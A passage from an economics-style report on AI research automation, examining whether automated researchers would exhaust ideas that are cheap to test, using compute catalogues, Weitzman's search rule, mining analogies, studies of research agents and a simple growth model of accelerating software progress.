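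Critics objected that the largest advances on Sanderson and colleagues' list all first appeared in small experiments, and the record supports them. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10^19 operations, about a day on one H100. Sanderson and colleagues note that mixture-of-experts already helped small models in 2017, and that researchers may often identify compute-dependent innovations in small experiments first. They sorted advances by the scale at which they help most, which doesn't show how much compute it takes to find them.

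The XLab experiments do not adequately support the claim. They included only one compute-dependent advance, multi-query attention, and the team judged it by its effect on training loss. But multi-query attention is meant to save memory when a model generates text, and an engineer can calculate that saving for a model of any size without training anything. The XLab team also cites a speech-recognition study in which LSTMs were more efficient than transformers at small sizes. On text, however, Gundlach's team found the transformer well ahead even at 10^15 operations.

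Josephson had already answered a related objection from Tom Davidson, who argued that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments and that progress had not slowed even though few groups do frontier-scale runs. Josephson replied that a "small" experiment at a leading company may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which probably gives enough signal to identify promising compute-dependent ideas.

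This drops the claim that tests must be run at frontier scale, so the dispute becomes one about compute budgets. A hundred H100s running for a week at 40% of their peak speed perform about 2.4 × 10^22 operations. One frontier pretraining run, estimated earlier at 5 × 10^26 operations, uses as much compute as about 20,000 experiments of that size. Running that many experiments would be a lot for a human research staff, but perhaps not for an automated workforce thousands of times larger.

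### What past innovations cost to develop

Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took a more direct approach. Meta and DeepSeek have published detailed accounts of how they trained the open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations in these models and their predecessors and, for each one, added up the compute used by all the experiments in the paper that introduced it.

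| Operations used in the original paper | Innovations | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | 9 | Several ways of spreading training over many chips |
| Below 10^20 | 5 | Transformer, AdamW |
| 10^20 to 10^21 | 4 | FlashAttention, a faster attention kernel |
| 10^21 to 10^22 | 6 | Grouped-query attention, a successor to multi-query attention |
| 10^22 to 10^23 | 5 | Llama 3's scaling laws |
| Above 10^23 | 7 | Chinchilla rule, DeepSeek's mixture of experts |

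Barnett wanted to find out whether governments could slow algorithmic progress by capping compute. A cap at the compute OpenAI used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, and so would a limit of eight H100s. The two caps exclude different innovations, and only about a third of the 36 would have been possible under both. Developers can check most of the nine in the first row of the table without a full training run, as with the faster kernels described earlier, but some of the tests need a lot of hardware for a short time. The developers of one method used the equivalent of about 480 H100s. Hardware matters less for a frontier company, which already owns the chips and can use a few hundred for an hour.

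The experiments behind all 36 innovations would use little of such a company's compute. The 36 totals add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 operations, or 0.3% of the frontier pretraining run in the estimate above. Even if the published experiments used only a hundredth of the compute that went into the research, all of that research would take less than a third of the compute for one such run.

However, the compute used per innovation has been rising fast. Excluding innovations that needed almost no compute, Barnett found that the number of operations per innovation grew 2.5-fold a year. Seven of the eight innovations from 2024 took more than 6 × 10^22 operations, over a thousand times as many as the transformer took. If the trend continued to 2028, the median would reach 10^24. We would expect this growth if researchers were running out of ideas that take little compute to test, but also if they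 simply had more compute and used it. Barnett found that innovations from teams with more hardware used more operations, which fits the second explanation but does not exclude the first.

The catalogue counts each innovation once, so we have to weight the innovations by their gains to estimate how much progress small experiments could have found. In Gundlach's revised total, the transformer accounts for 72% of the doublings and the Chinchilla rule for 16%. The transformer was also among the innovations that took the least compute to develop, while the Chinchilla rule took more than 2,000 times as much.

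### Three different answers about the cheap stock

| Advance | Compute its developers used | Gain in smaller runs | Gain at about 10^22 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 6 to 8 at 10^15 | About 350 |
| Mixture of experts | Small models in 2017; 1.2 × 10^23 for DeepSeek's 2024 version | 1.7 to 20 at 10^20 | 2 to 7 |
| Chinchilla rule | 10^23 | Almost none at 10^20 | 3.7 |

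The compute that developers used suggests, though not reliably, that many algorithmic ideas can be tested with little compute. Even the papers that used the most compute used a small fraction of what a frontier company has today. But developers can use more compute than a test needs, as they may have done in 2024, and they can publish an idea before anyone knows whether it works at full scale.

The smallest run that shows a benefit is closer to the definition of test cost. By this measure, the transformer and the minor changes to it were cheap to test, except perhaps for some refinements to mixture of experts. Together they account for about 84% of the doublings in Gundlach's revised total. The remaining 16% comes from the Chinchilla rule, whose classification is debatable. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons why this correction to the earlier scaling rule took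 until 2022: it made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it took an expensive set of large runs. But later work traced the error in the earlier rule partly to mistakes that a careful small experiment could have avoided, such as leaving some of the parameters out of the count. A team could then have predicted the gain at large scale by extrapolating from small runs that showed almost none, though it would have needed a lot of confidence in its curves to act on the prediction.

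Judging past progress by the scale at which gains become large gives the most pessimistic picture, because half of the doublings in the first version of Gundlach's total disappear at 10^18 operations. This dependence on scale limits the benefit of ideas more than it limits who can find them. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms raise an AI system's capabilities only if there is enough training compute to exploit them. Automated researchers could then find any number of excellent algorithms through small experiments and get almost no benefit until the company bought more chips.

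A real company would be somewhere in between. It already trains at 5 × 10^26 operations, so a new scale-dependent idea would immediately bring its full gain at that size. With hardware fixed, that gain would not keep growing each year as the transformer's did, which is one reason estimates of r from past data may be too high.

Past progress therefore contains fewer ideas than a smooth curve suggests. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of transformers that all use the same algorithm, including a mixture of experts with a constant gain of 2, and differ only in training compute. Their algorithmic efficiency rises by 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but not at all when measured against dense transformers. If one idea produced most of the doublings in the record, then using that record to estimate how many doublings small experiments could still find mostly means guessing whether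 there is another idea like the transformer. The evidence on small changes is more useful for a lower bound. It suggests that without another such idea the remaining stock would be modest, at 1.4 doublings if we go by the ablations, or several more if we include data and faster code.

### Why published successes are a biased sample

The record contains only ideas that someone had enough compute to test. Suppose that half of all good ideas show no benefit below 10^25 operations. Until recently nobody could routinely run experiments of that size, so Barnett's catalogue would look the same whether or not those ideas existed. The catalogue shows that many ideas could be tested with little compute, but not what share of the remaining ideas can be. Some may only become testable with more compute.

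The most famous advances are also a biased sample because they tend to have large effects. Large gains take fewer runs to detect, so these advances were probably easier to find than typical ones. The small amount of compute they took is therefore weak evidence of how much a company would need to find the many small improvements that come afterwards.

Papers also leave out most of the search for ideas that work. Barnett warns that the totals omit failed experiments, preliminary work, and later studies that confirm an innovation at larger scale. If one idea in ten works and all ten take the same compute to test, the compute per success is ten times the published figure. Each idea may still take little compute to test, but automated researchers would use up their experiment compute faster than the catalogue suggests.

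There is also a bias in the other direction, because researchers had plenty of compute for these papers and little reason to use less. Barnett expects that under a compute cap they would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and turn to ideas that need less compute. Some innovations that appear in the catalogue as needing a lot of compute would then turn out to need little.

The gap left by secrecy is the hardest to correct for. The companies with the most compute publish the least about their methods, so ideas that only they had enough compute to test are the most likely to be missing from the three studies. The studies also concentrate on pretraining, and none measured how much compute it took to discover reinforcement learning on reasoning, which Forethought thinks is probably responsible for the greatest single leap in AI performance of the last few years.

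## Why automated researchers would test the cheap ideas first

The depletion argument also depends on automated researchers starting with the ideas that are cheap to test. A company that wants the largest gain might instead start with its most promising idea, whatever the test costs. Nobody has run a fully automated AI laboratory yet, so we have to rely on economists' work on the best order for a costly search, and on how today's AI research agents behave.

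### A rule for costly search

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, Weitzman (1979) imagined a set of closed boxes, each holding an unknown reward. The searcher pays a fee for each box opened and can stop at any time, keeping the best reward found so far. Weitzman proved that the best strategy is to give each box a score that depends on that box alone, open the boxes from highest score to lowest, and stop once the best reward found is higher than every remaining score.

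For an idea that either works or fails, the score is easy to derive. Let p be the chance that the idea works, V its value if it does, and c its test cost. Suppose the company already has something worth z. The test costs c and has a chance p of replacing z with V, so the expected improvement is p(V − z). The company is indifferent about running the test when this equals c, which gives

z = V − c/p

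This z is the idea's reservation value. The term c/p is the average amount a company would spend on such tests for each success.

If all ideas have the same value, the rule puts the one with the highest chance of success per unit of cost first. If their values differ, an expensive test can go first. In Weitzman's example, a firm can develop either of two technologies for making the same product. The first costs 15, takes one period, and saves either 100 or 55 with equal probability. The second costs 20, takes two periods, and has a one-in-five chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. At 10% interest per period, the first project is worth 55.5 on its own and the second only 19.7. Yet the firm does slightly better by starting with the second (56.3 against 55.9), because a success would save it the cost of the first, which it could still develop after a failure.

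### What free labour does to the order

Weitzman's rule doesn't always favour cheap tests, but automation changes the costs that go into it. Suppose two ideas are each worth 100 and each have a one in ten chance of working. One needs 6 units of labour and 1 of compute to test, and the other needs 2 of labour and 5 of compute. At a price of 1 per unit, both tests cost 7 and both ideas have a reservation value of 30, so the company has no reason to test one before the other.

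| Idea | Reservation value with human labour | With free labour | With free labour and compute at twice the price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 labour, 1 compute | 30 | 90 | 80 |
| 2 labour, 5 compute | 30 | 50 | 0 |

When labour becomes free, the idea that needs little compute gets tested first. The last column covers the case where a much larger workforce competes for the same chips and raises the price of compute. If that price doubles, the compute-heavy idea is no longer worth testing.

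Automation most helps ideas that need a lot of labour and little compute, some of which used to be expensive to try. A complicated GPU kernel, for example, might take an engineer months to write but only minutes to test. Automation therefore adds to the stock of ideas that are cheap to try, as well as using it up faster.

Weitzman's searcher keeps only one reward. That fits a choice between rival optimisers, but a company can adopt a new optimiser, a better data filter and a faster kernel together. It then wants to test every idea whose expected gain exceeds its cost, and only has to choose the order. Suppose one test occupies the company's chips for a week and another for five weeks. If the short test runs first, its gain arrives five weeks earlier and the other gain one week later. The long test should therefore go first only if its expected gain is more than five times as large as the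 short test's.

In the example, if labour is free, the compute-heavy idea needs a value above 140 to be tested first under Weitzman's rule, but above 500 if the company can keep both gains. Real ideas probably fall between these cases, since Gundlach and colleagues found that improvements to the transformer saved much less together than their separate gains would suggest.

Competition for chips also affects the order of tests more than the compute a test uses relative to its possible gain. An idea that saves 1% of a frontier training run of 5 × 10^26 operations would save 5 × 10^24 operations. Testing it on a hundred H100s for a week uses about 2.4 × 10^22. Even if only one such idea in ten works, the tests use about 5% of the compute that each success saves, so the compute needed for a test would hardly lower the idea's ranking under Weitzman's formula. The main reason to put off the test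 is that it would delay many smaller ones. If automated researchers produced only a few good ideas a month, the company could test them all and the order would hardly matter.

### The comparison with mining

Economists reached a similar conclusion about mines. In *Extracting Several Resource Deposits of Unknown Size*, Kemp and Long (2007) credit Orris Herfindahl with showing in 1967 that a society should exhaust a low-cost deposit before starting on a high-cost one. Robert Solow and Frederic Wan later confirmed the result for an economy that accumulates capital.

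Automated researchers would test the cheap ideas first because money spent later costs less in today's terms. Suppose a country needs one load of ore this year and one next year, and can get one for 10 and the other for 30. At 10% interest, taking the cheap load first costs 10 + 30/1.1 = 37.3, and taking the expensive one first costs 39.1. Herfindahl, quoted in Gaffney's *Extractive Resources and Taxation* (1967), explains that the labour and equipment saved by working the better deposits first can produce other things in the meantime. In AI research, an early gain in efficiency can similarly make later experiments cheaper. Weitzman recognised that such interim benefits could justify starting with a cheap, low-risk project, even if his rule would put another first.

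The comparison is imperfect because a tonne of copper sells for the same price whichever mine it comes from, whereas ideas differ greatly in value. Later work on mining also found exceptions that matter for AI. Sinn (1981) showed that the order can depend on how wages change. If the wage, discounted at the interest rate, is falling, the mine that needs the least labour should be worked first, because waiting makes the others cheaper. Freni (2009), in *Factor Intensity and Order of Resource Extraction*, studied mines that need both labour and land, and found that changing prices for these inputs can make it best to exploit an expensive deposit before a cheap one, or to abandon the cheap one for a while and return later.

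In AI, this implies that the best order for testing ideas changes when automation arrives. A company that expects labour to become almost free next year should spend this year on tests that need much compute and little labour, and leave the labour-heavy ideas for the automated researchers. I doubt that many companies plan this, but a shortage of engineers has the same effect. Automated researchers would then start with a larger stock of ideas that are cheap to test. Once labour is almost free, waiting can't make it much cheaper, but new chips or better algorithms may still make compute cheaper, so companies then have a reason to postpone the compute-heavy ideas.

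### When an expensive idea goes first

The simplest exception is a compute-heavy idea that is worth much more than the others, as in the thresholds of 140 and 500 above. Part of that value may come from how long the benefit lasts. If both ideas in the example bring the same gain per month but the compute-heavy one stays useful more than five times as long, the company should test it first even if it can keep both gains. But the compute needed to test an idea is a poor predictor of how long the idea will stay useful. AdamW, for example, took little compute to develop and remained the usual optimiser for years.

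A large run can also test several ideas at once. If one run that uses 5 units could test five ideas, each test would use 1 unit, and the disadvantage in the example would disappear. But a single run with five changes gives only their combined result, so the team can't tell which of them helped. The company may not need to know, because it has to train its next frontier model anyway and can include a promising change without a separate test. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, found that the best order can differ from Weitzman's if the searcher may take a box without opening it.

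Some large experiments are worth running early because they help researchers interpret small ones. A set of runs at many sizes, like those behind the Chinchilla rule, shows how results change with scale. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should open a box sooner if its contents reveal something about the others. Kemp and Long prove a version of this for two mines with equal extraction costs, one of which may have a second layer underneath. The owner should dig that one first to learn sooner whether the layer exists.

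The most important exception is probably the need to confirm small-test results at larger scale. Suppose the compute-light idea needs 1 unit of compute for a small test and, if it passes, 20 more for a test near full scale. One idea in ten works, but noise lets another one in ten pass the small test. The expected compute is then 1 + 0.2 × 20 = 5 units, the same as for the compute-heavy idea, and with free labour both have a reservation value of 50. A 20-fold difference is not extreme, since the largest run in the experiments with the optimiser Muon used nearly 700 times as much compute as the smallest. Automated researchers may still run the small tests first, but the confirmation runs would compete with the compute-heavy ideas for the same chips.

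Managers can also set aside compute for large experiments. One researcher Forethought interviewed said companies already plan their chip use closely, especially for large-scale experiments. With compute set aside, a company would test cheap and expensive ideas at the same time, although the cheap ones would still produce results sooner. If the company in the example split its compute equally between ideas like its cheap one and ideas like its expensive one, it would complete five cheap tests for every expensive test. The cheap ideas could therefore run out first even if nobody preferred to test them, as long as there aren't many more of them than expensive ones.

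### What researchers expected

Forethought's interviewers asked the five researchers to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each thinking 30 times as fast, while compute kept growing at its usual rate. Besides the saving in coding time, the interviewers gave another reason to expect small experiments to gain more than large ones. Perfect code would save less time on large runs because teams already remove most bugs in small runs first.

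The researchers disagreed about how much a company would gain by running experiments at smaller scales wherever possible. One estimated a 5% speed-up, another 15 to 20%, and a third estimated a tenfold speed-up. Another suggestion was that automated researchers would specialise models through fine-tuning, which uses little compute and depends more on talent.

One researcher came close to the full depletion argument, predicting that after the readily available advances, further algorithmic work would bring diminishing returns unless compute also grew. Three gave estimates for more than one period. One expected three years of normal progress in under four months but ten years of progress in three or four years, which means progress would start at ten times the normal speed and then slow to about two to two and a half times. The other two expected progress to keep speeding up. One of them thought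 three years of progress would take one year and ten years of progress would take one or two.

These are guesses from March 2024, before AI agents could do much research, by five people the interviewers reached through their own contacts. The interviews support the claim that cheap labour helps small experiments most, but they don't settle whether a slowdown would follow.

### What current agents do

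Agents already propose more ideas than they can test. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had language models rank an agent's candidate ideas before the agent tested them. One version ranked them using only the plans, code and earlier results, while another could also run small pilot experiments. With either version, the agent took about 15 hours to match what it achieved in 24 hours without ranking. The average final score was 0.684 without ranking, 0.711 with ranking alone, and 0.729 with ranking and pilots.

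Small pilots can favour ideas that are cheap to test even if the agent has no preference for them. If an agent first tests every idea in a small run, ideas that help only in large runs will fail, and the agent may never propose a large run for them. Foster and colleagues did not examine this possibility, but agents in a study of less structured research rejected ideas after inadequate tests.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two unpublished conference papers. In these "shadow evaluations", the agents did not see the papers, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model has changed. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for calls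 to AI models, and separate credit for GPUs.

The agents did almost all of the engineering themselves and used hundreds of GPU-hours, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Each agent began with its most ambitious hypothesis rather than an easy one, but dropped it within ten hours, after tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model credit unspent, so lack of money doesn't explain the small tests. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

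A test that is too small can reject a good idea. Suppose an idea's true gain is half the standard deviation between runs. If an agent compares one run with the idea to one run without it, the idea will look worse than the old method about 36% of the time. If the agent drops every idea that fails such a test, good ideas might seem to have run out when a more careful researcher could still recover the ones it dropped.

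Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Newer models are also better at choosing experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn found that Opus 4.8 used compute about 0.84 times as efficiently as the best human attempts on their research problems, while Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. But those problems came with a clear score. When they hid the scoring method from an earlier model, Opus 5.0, on four of the problems, its efficiency roughly halved, although with so few problems the drop could be due to chance. If the drop is real, managers would have a reason to give agents problems with quick, clear feedback, many of which are cheap to test.

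Tang and Yang (2026) compared the originality of AI research ideas and human papers in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*. They used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 12 scientific fields. Each run started from five related papers and instructions to produce novel ideas. They then converted the ideas and papers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and measured the distances between them. AI ideas in the same research area were closer together than human papers were, with an average distance of 0.554 compared with 0.599. The AI ideas were also closer to their starting papers than later human papers citing those starting papers were, with an average distance of 0.322 compared with 0.410.

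This clustering matters to the depletion argument because, if thousands of automated researchers keep proposing similar ideas, they could exhaust the ideas they can think of while others that are cheap to test remain. It does not show that agents prefer cheap tests. A slight change to a frontier model's design may be very close to existing work and still need an enormous run, while a strange new training rule may take an afternoon to test. Four of the five models were fairly small, with 8 to 35 billion parameters, but the largest, GPT-5.4, produced the least varied ideas.

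Jaffe and Sherburn also checked for originality by having a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI models submitted. None contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the human experts' solutions did either, so the 40-hour limit on computing time may explain the lack of new components better than any weakness of AI. Every experiment also ran on a single chip, so neither humans nor models could test an idea that needed a large run.

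There is therefore little direct evidence on whether agents prefer ideas that take less compute to test. To measure this preference, an experimenter would have to give agents a limited amount of compute to divide among similarly promising ideas whose tests require different amounts. *PrimeScientist* (2026) studies how agents should divide their effort among research directions, but it limits only the tokens they use and leaves separate limits on hardware to future work. *RSIGym* (2026) comes closer because it gives an agent a visible budget, deducts from it for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and lets the experimenter vary the total. An experimenter could cut that budget and see whether the agent switches to ideas with smaller tests or keeps the same ideas and runs tests that are too small.

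## A model in which the cheap ideas run out

The model below illustrates how much progress could speed up before the ideas that are cheap to test run out, if automated researchers test those ideas first. It was built for this report from standard parts, combining the law of motion from growth economics with a finite stock of ideas. Nobody has fitted it to data, so its numbers are not forecasts.

The law of motion can't produce a halt without the finite stock. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that diminishing returns in a power law make each advance harder but never stop progress.

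### The cheap stock

Suppose the cheaply testable ideas can double software efficiency S times in total, and researchers have already found s of those doublings. Compute for testing these ideas is plentiful for now, so only labour limits progress. With a fixed number of chips, the automated workforce doubles whenever software efficiency does, so after s doublings it is 2^s times its original size. Some of the extra work is wasted when it is done in parallel, so the larger workforce multiplies the speed of progress by only 2^(λs), where λ is less than 1.

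The hit rate, meaning the software gain per unit of effort, falls in proportion to what is left. Imagine people digging at random in a field with 60 buried coins. Once they have found 30, each new hole is half as likely to turn one up. Together these give

speed = g0 × 2^(λs) × (1 − s/S)

where g0 is the starting speed in doublings per year. To keep things simple, assume that the first automated researchers do exactly as well as the human staff they replace. Then g0 is also the speed before automation, and a fall below it is a stall.

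At first, growth in the workforce more than offsets the fall in the hit rate, but later it does not. With S = 6 and λ = 1, the first doubling doubles the workforce and lowers the hit rate by a sixth. Going from 5 doublings to 5.5 enlarges the workforce by 41% but halves the hit rate.

### When acceleration stops

To find r we need β, the percentage by which a given effort slows down when software improves by 1%. An improvement of 1% is 0.0144 doublings. Taking that much from a stock with S − s doublings left lowers the hit rate by 1.44/(S − s) percent, so that is β. Dividing λ by it gives

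r = 0.693 × λ × (S − s)

With λ = 1, r falls to 1 when 1.44 doublings remain, and acceleration stops. The workforce is then 2^(S − 1.44), or 2^S/2.718, times its original size, and the hit rate is 1.44/S times its original value. Multiplying these factors gives a peak speed of 2^S/(1.884 × S) times the starting speed.

| Cheap stock (doublings) | Found when speed peaks | Peak speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
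| 3 | 1.56 | 1.4 |
| 6 | 4.56 | 5.7 |
| 10 | 8.56 | 54 |

The peak depends heavily on S, which nobody knows. The earlier evidence on small improvements to language models suggested that between 1.4 doublings and several more remain. At the bottom of that range there is no acceleration, because r starts just below 1.

The peak is equally sensitive to λ. For other values of λ, the formula becomes 2^(λS)/(1.884 × λS), so the peak depends only on the product λS. With λ = 0.5, a stock of 6 gives a peak of only 1.4 times the starting speed, the same as a stock of 3 with λ = 1.

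The exponent could be that low even if researchers wasted no effort. Chan and colleagues note that published estimates of r measure training efficiency, whereas the size of an automated workforce depends on what the systems cost to run. Forethought estimates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency cuts the cost of running a model by a factor of two to four. The workforce would then grow by a factor between 2^(s/2) and 2^s, and the peak for a stock of 6 would lie between 1.4 and 5.7.

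The rise also takes much longer than the fall. With S = 6, λ = 1 and a starting speed of one doubling a year, speed peaks after about 22 months. It returns to its starting level four and a half months later, because by then a workforce more than twenty times its original size is searching for the last quarter of the stock. If automation also brought an immediate jump in speed, the whole sequence would be shorter. Forethought's central guess is an eightfold jump, which would make speed peak in less than three months.

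### Returns that seem to rise

Among cheaply testable ideas alone, r only falls. If S = 6, it starts at 4.16 and drops by 0.69 with each doubling. The feedback in a whole research programme can still strengthen for a while, because no company works only on cheaply testable ideas.

The model now also includes a stream of ideas that take a lot of compute to test. This stream yields 2 doublings a year and depends entirely on compute, so extra labour doesn't speed it up. The stream of ideas that take little compute to test starts at 1 doubling a year, a third of the total. In this first version of the model, only gains from that stream enlarge the workforce.

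The cheap stream's own net feedback is λ − β, or 1 − 1.44/(S − s). Multiplying this by the cheap stream's share of total speed gives the programme's net feedback, which here means the percentage change in total speed when cheap ideas improve software by 1%. At the start, the programme's net feedback is a third of 0.76, or 0.25. After two doublings from cheap ideas, the cheap stream's own feedback has fallen to 0.64, but its share of total speed has grown to 57%, so the programme's net feedback has risen to 0.37.

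| Cheap doublings found | Months elapsed | r within the cheap stock | Cheap speed (doublings a year) | Total speed (doublings a year) | Net feedback, whole programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.16 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 3.47 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 15.1 | 2.77 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 18.8 | 2.08 | 4.0 | 6.0 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 21.3 | 1.39 | 5.3 | 7.3 | 0.20 |
| 4.56 | 22.5 | 1.00 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0 |
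| 5 | 23.5 | 0.69 | 5.3 | 7.3 | −0.32 |
| 5.5 | 24.8 | 0.35 | 3.8 | 5.8 | −1.23 |
| 5.9 | 27.0 | 0.07 | 1.0 | 3.0 | −4.5 |

Expensive ideas also raise the software level, so we can instead measure feedback per 1% of all software progress. The figures are then lower (0.08 at the start and 0.21 after two cheap doublings), but they rise and fall in the same way and reach zero at the same point.

A forecaster who saw only the total would be badly misled. For the first fifteen months, progress accelerates and the feedback strengthens, which looks like the beginning of a software intelligence explosion. Seven months later, speed has peaked. The forecaster would need separate records for cheap and expensive ideas to see the warning sign, which is the falling r within the cheap stock.

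The assumption that only cheap gains enlarge the workforce is also unrealistic, because expensive gains make AI models cheaper to run too. If both kinds count, the same stock of ideas produces a shorter boom with a higher peak. The cheap stream peaks at about 20 doublings a year instead of 5.7, after 11 months instead of 22. Total speed then falls towards the expensive stream's 2 doublings a year, a third below where it started, unless the expensive stream has sped up by then.

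### When cheap tests use up the compute

The model so far assumes enough chips for every low-compute test anyone wants to run. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 20 million researcher-days of work per day makes this doubtful. Suppose a company used 5 × 10^26 operations on experiments every hundred days, as much compute as a frontier pretraining run takes. Shared equally, that would give each automated researcher one H100 for one day about every four and a half months. With a workforce of that size, chips would be scarce even for tests that need only one chip for an afternoon.

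If the chips allow only four times as many tests as at the start, then with S = 6 and λ = 1 the workforce reaches that limit after two doublings. Adding researchers then has no effect, so speed depends only on the hit rate and starts to fall immediately. Speed peaks at 2.7 times its starting level instead of 5.7. The decline is gentler, taking about 18 months to return speed to its starting level, and a quarter of the easily tested ideas are still unfound when the stall begins. Company managers might well conclude that they had run out of ideas when they were short of chips.

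Better software could raise the limit by reducing the compute each test needs. Automated researchers could also choose their tests better, which would raise the hit rate without using more compute. Jaffe and Sherburn examined how much this matters in the AI Futures Model, a forecasting model in which improved research judgement alone can make progress accelerate without limit. This happened in 51% of simulations under the model's original settings, and in 88% when they substituted their own, higher estimate of how quickly judgement improves as models become more capable. Their estimate comes from their single-chip problems, so it applies best to tests that need little compute. But if the stock of ideas is fixed, researchers who choose better only find the same ideas with fewer tests, so the rate of discovery peaks higher and the ideas run out sooner.

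### Limits on parallel research

The factor 2^(λs) implies that a large enough workforce could make progress as fast as we like. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that this is implausible. Engineers who join a robot factory today won't double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them there are, because they have to find, install and test improvements over several rounds. A field can absorb only so much research effort at any moment, and raising that limit takes research too.

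Trammell distinguishes three cases. If the ability to coordinate researchers improves at least as fast as their numbers grow, the standard result holds. If it improves more slowly than their numbers grow but faster than the technology improves, progress still explodes, but later. If it improves just fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once but not keep raising it. In the cheap-stock model, capping effort at four times its original level gives the same curve whether the cap comes from coordination or from chips.

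Some of the waste is already visible among small groups of agents. *Stateless Language Agents* (2026) describes two agents that shared notes while rewriting a software library in assembly language. Within 13 minutes they had built two features twice, and neither repeat improved the best score. In one case an agent had announced what it was doing, but the other would have known only if it had reread the right note.

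Groups of agents do better when they are well organised. In *AReaL-RSI* (2026), agents with shared experience and specialised roles wrote GPU kernels that ran in 1.9% to 27.5% less time than those written by agents exploring independently. Agents that shared experience but had no specialised roles did worse than agents with both in all seven comparisons. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) let agents form their own teams and criticise one another's proposals before using compute on them. In training a small language model, the teams needed 34 experiments to reach a score that took a single agent 65. We can't tell from these results what happens with a million agents, and Trammell suggests finding out by giving ever larger groups the same problem for the same length of time.

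These limits probably affect cheap ideas less than expensive ones. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, Nelson (1959) developed a model to help the US Air Force apply the finding that parallel projects are most worthwhile in the early, cheaper stages of development. A company can afford to run a hundred small tests at once and discard most of the results. This suggests a higher λ for the cheap stock, and so a stronger boom, than estimates from research as a whole would imply.

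Time is harder to save than effort. Software gains enlarge or improve the workforce only after a company has built them into the models that do the research. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and shows that progress cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero. At the model's peak of 5.7 doublings a year, a doubling takes about two months. If retraining took three months, the workforce would be running on software more than a doubling out of date, and the peak would be lower. Forethought found almost no difference when it included retraining time in its simulation, but it assumed that developers could use part of each software gain to shorten training.

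### A shortage of tests or a ceiling on software

Progress follows a similar curve in Forethought's simulation, where r also falls steadily to zero as software nears its ceiling. The likeness is mathematical. If the hit rate falls as the fraction left raised to some power m, then

r = 0.693 × λ × (S − s)/m

which is a straight line for any m. The cheap-stock model sets m at 1. Forethought's central assumptions are a starting r of 1.2, a ceiling about 36 doublings away, and a 23% rise in speed when labour doubles (an exponent of 0.3). Together they imply an m of about 6.

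The cheap-stock model can have the same starting r and the same exponent as Forethought's only if the stock holds 5.8 doublings. Acceleration then continues for six doublings in Forethought's version and for one in the cheap-stock version. If both begin with the eightfold jump, progress in Forethought's version falls below its pre-automation speed after about 25 doublings, a 30-million-fold improvement in software. In the cheap-stock version, this happens after 5.5 doublings, when software is about 46 times better. A forecaster could not tell which of the two lay ahead by measuring r at the start.

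The feedback adds little to the peak in either case. Speed rises only about 12% above its level just after the jump in Forethought's version, and 2% in the other. For the stock of cheaply testable ideas, the peak speed as a multiple of the starting speed is e^(r − 1)/r, where r is its starting value. This is 3.7 even when r is 3.6, the top of Forethought's range. The sixfold boom in the table needs an r above 4. That is possible, since Forethought's estimates are for research as a whole and cheaply testable ideas may respond better to labour, but nobody has measured whether they do.

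Forethought does adjust for fixed hardware. OpenAI estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of image recognition had halved every 16 months. Epoch AI, using a method that let the scale of hardware grow, estimated 9 months. Forethought multiplied r by 9/16, which cut it from 3 to 1.7. This one-off cut lowers r along its whole path, whereas running out of ideas that can be tested with little compute would make r keep falling, much faster than the distance to the ceiling suggests. Forethought concedes that returns might worsen far from any ceiling if large gains need enormous experiments that nobody can run. It adds that they might equally hold up until software is within a factor of ten of the ceiling.

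If software has reached a true ceiling, nothing better exists, so extra chips can run more or larger models but can't restart software progress. More chips, or tests that need less compute, would help a company that has only run out of ideas it can test with little compute, because it could then test others. A company whose progress had stalled could find out which problem it had by giving one team a far larger experiment budget.

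Extra chips might also arrive sooner than the model assumes. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research in several sectors that feed one another, with higher output funding more research. In its simulation, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of work in other sectors leads to explosive growth within six years. The boom in the cheap-stock table ends after just over two years, so most of the extra chips would come too late to prevent a stall but might shorten it.

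### How fast the hit rate falls

The assumption that the hit rate falls in proportion to the number of coins left is simple, but it is the hardest to defend. It describes people who dig at random and forget where they have dug. If they kept perfect records and never dug the same hole twice, coins would make up a constant share of the untouched ground, so the hit rate would not fall until the last coin was found. If they had a good map and dug in the most promising places first, the hit rate would fall faster than in proportion to the coins left. Automated researchers would do some of both, since they can log every failure and rank ideas before testing them.

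| How the hit rate falls (S = 6, λ = 1) | Found when speed peaks | Peak speed (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant until the stock is empty | 6 | 64 |
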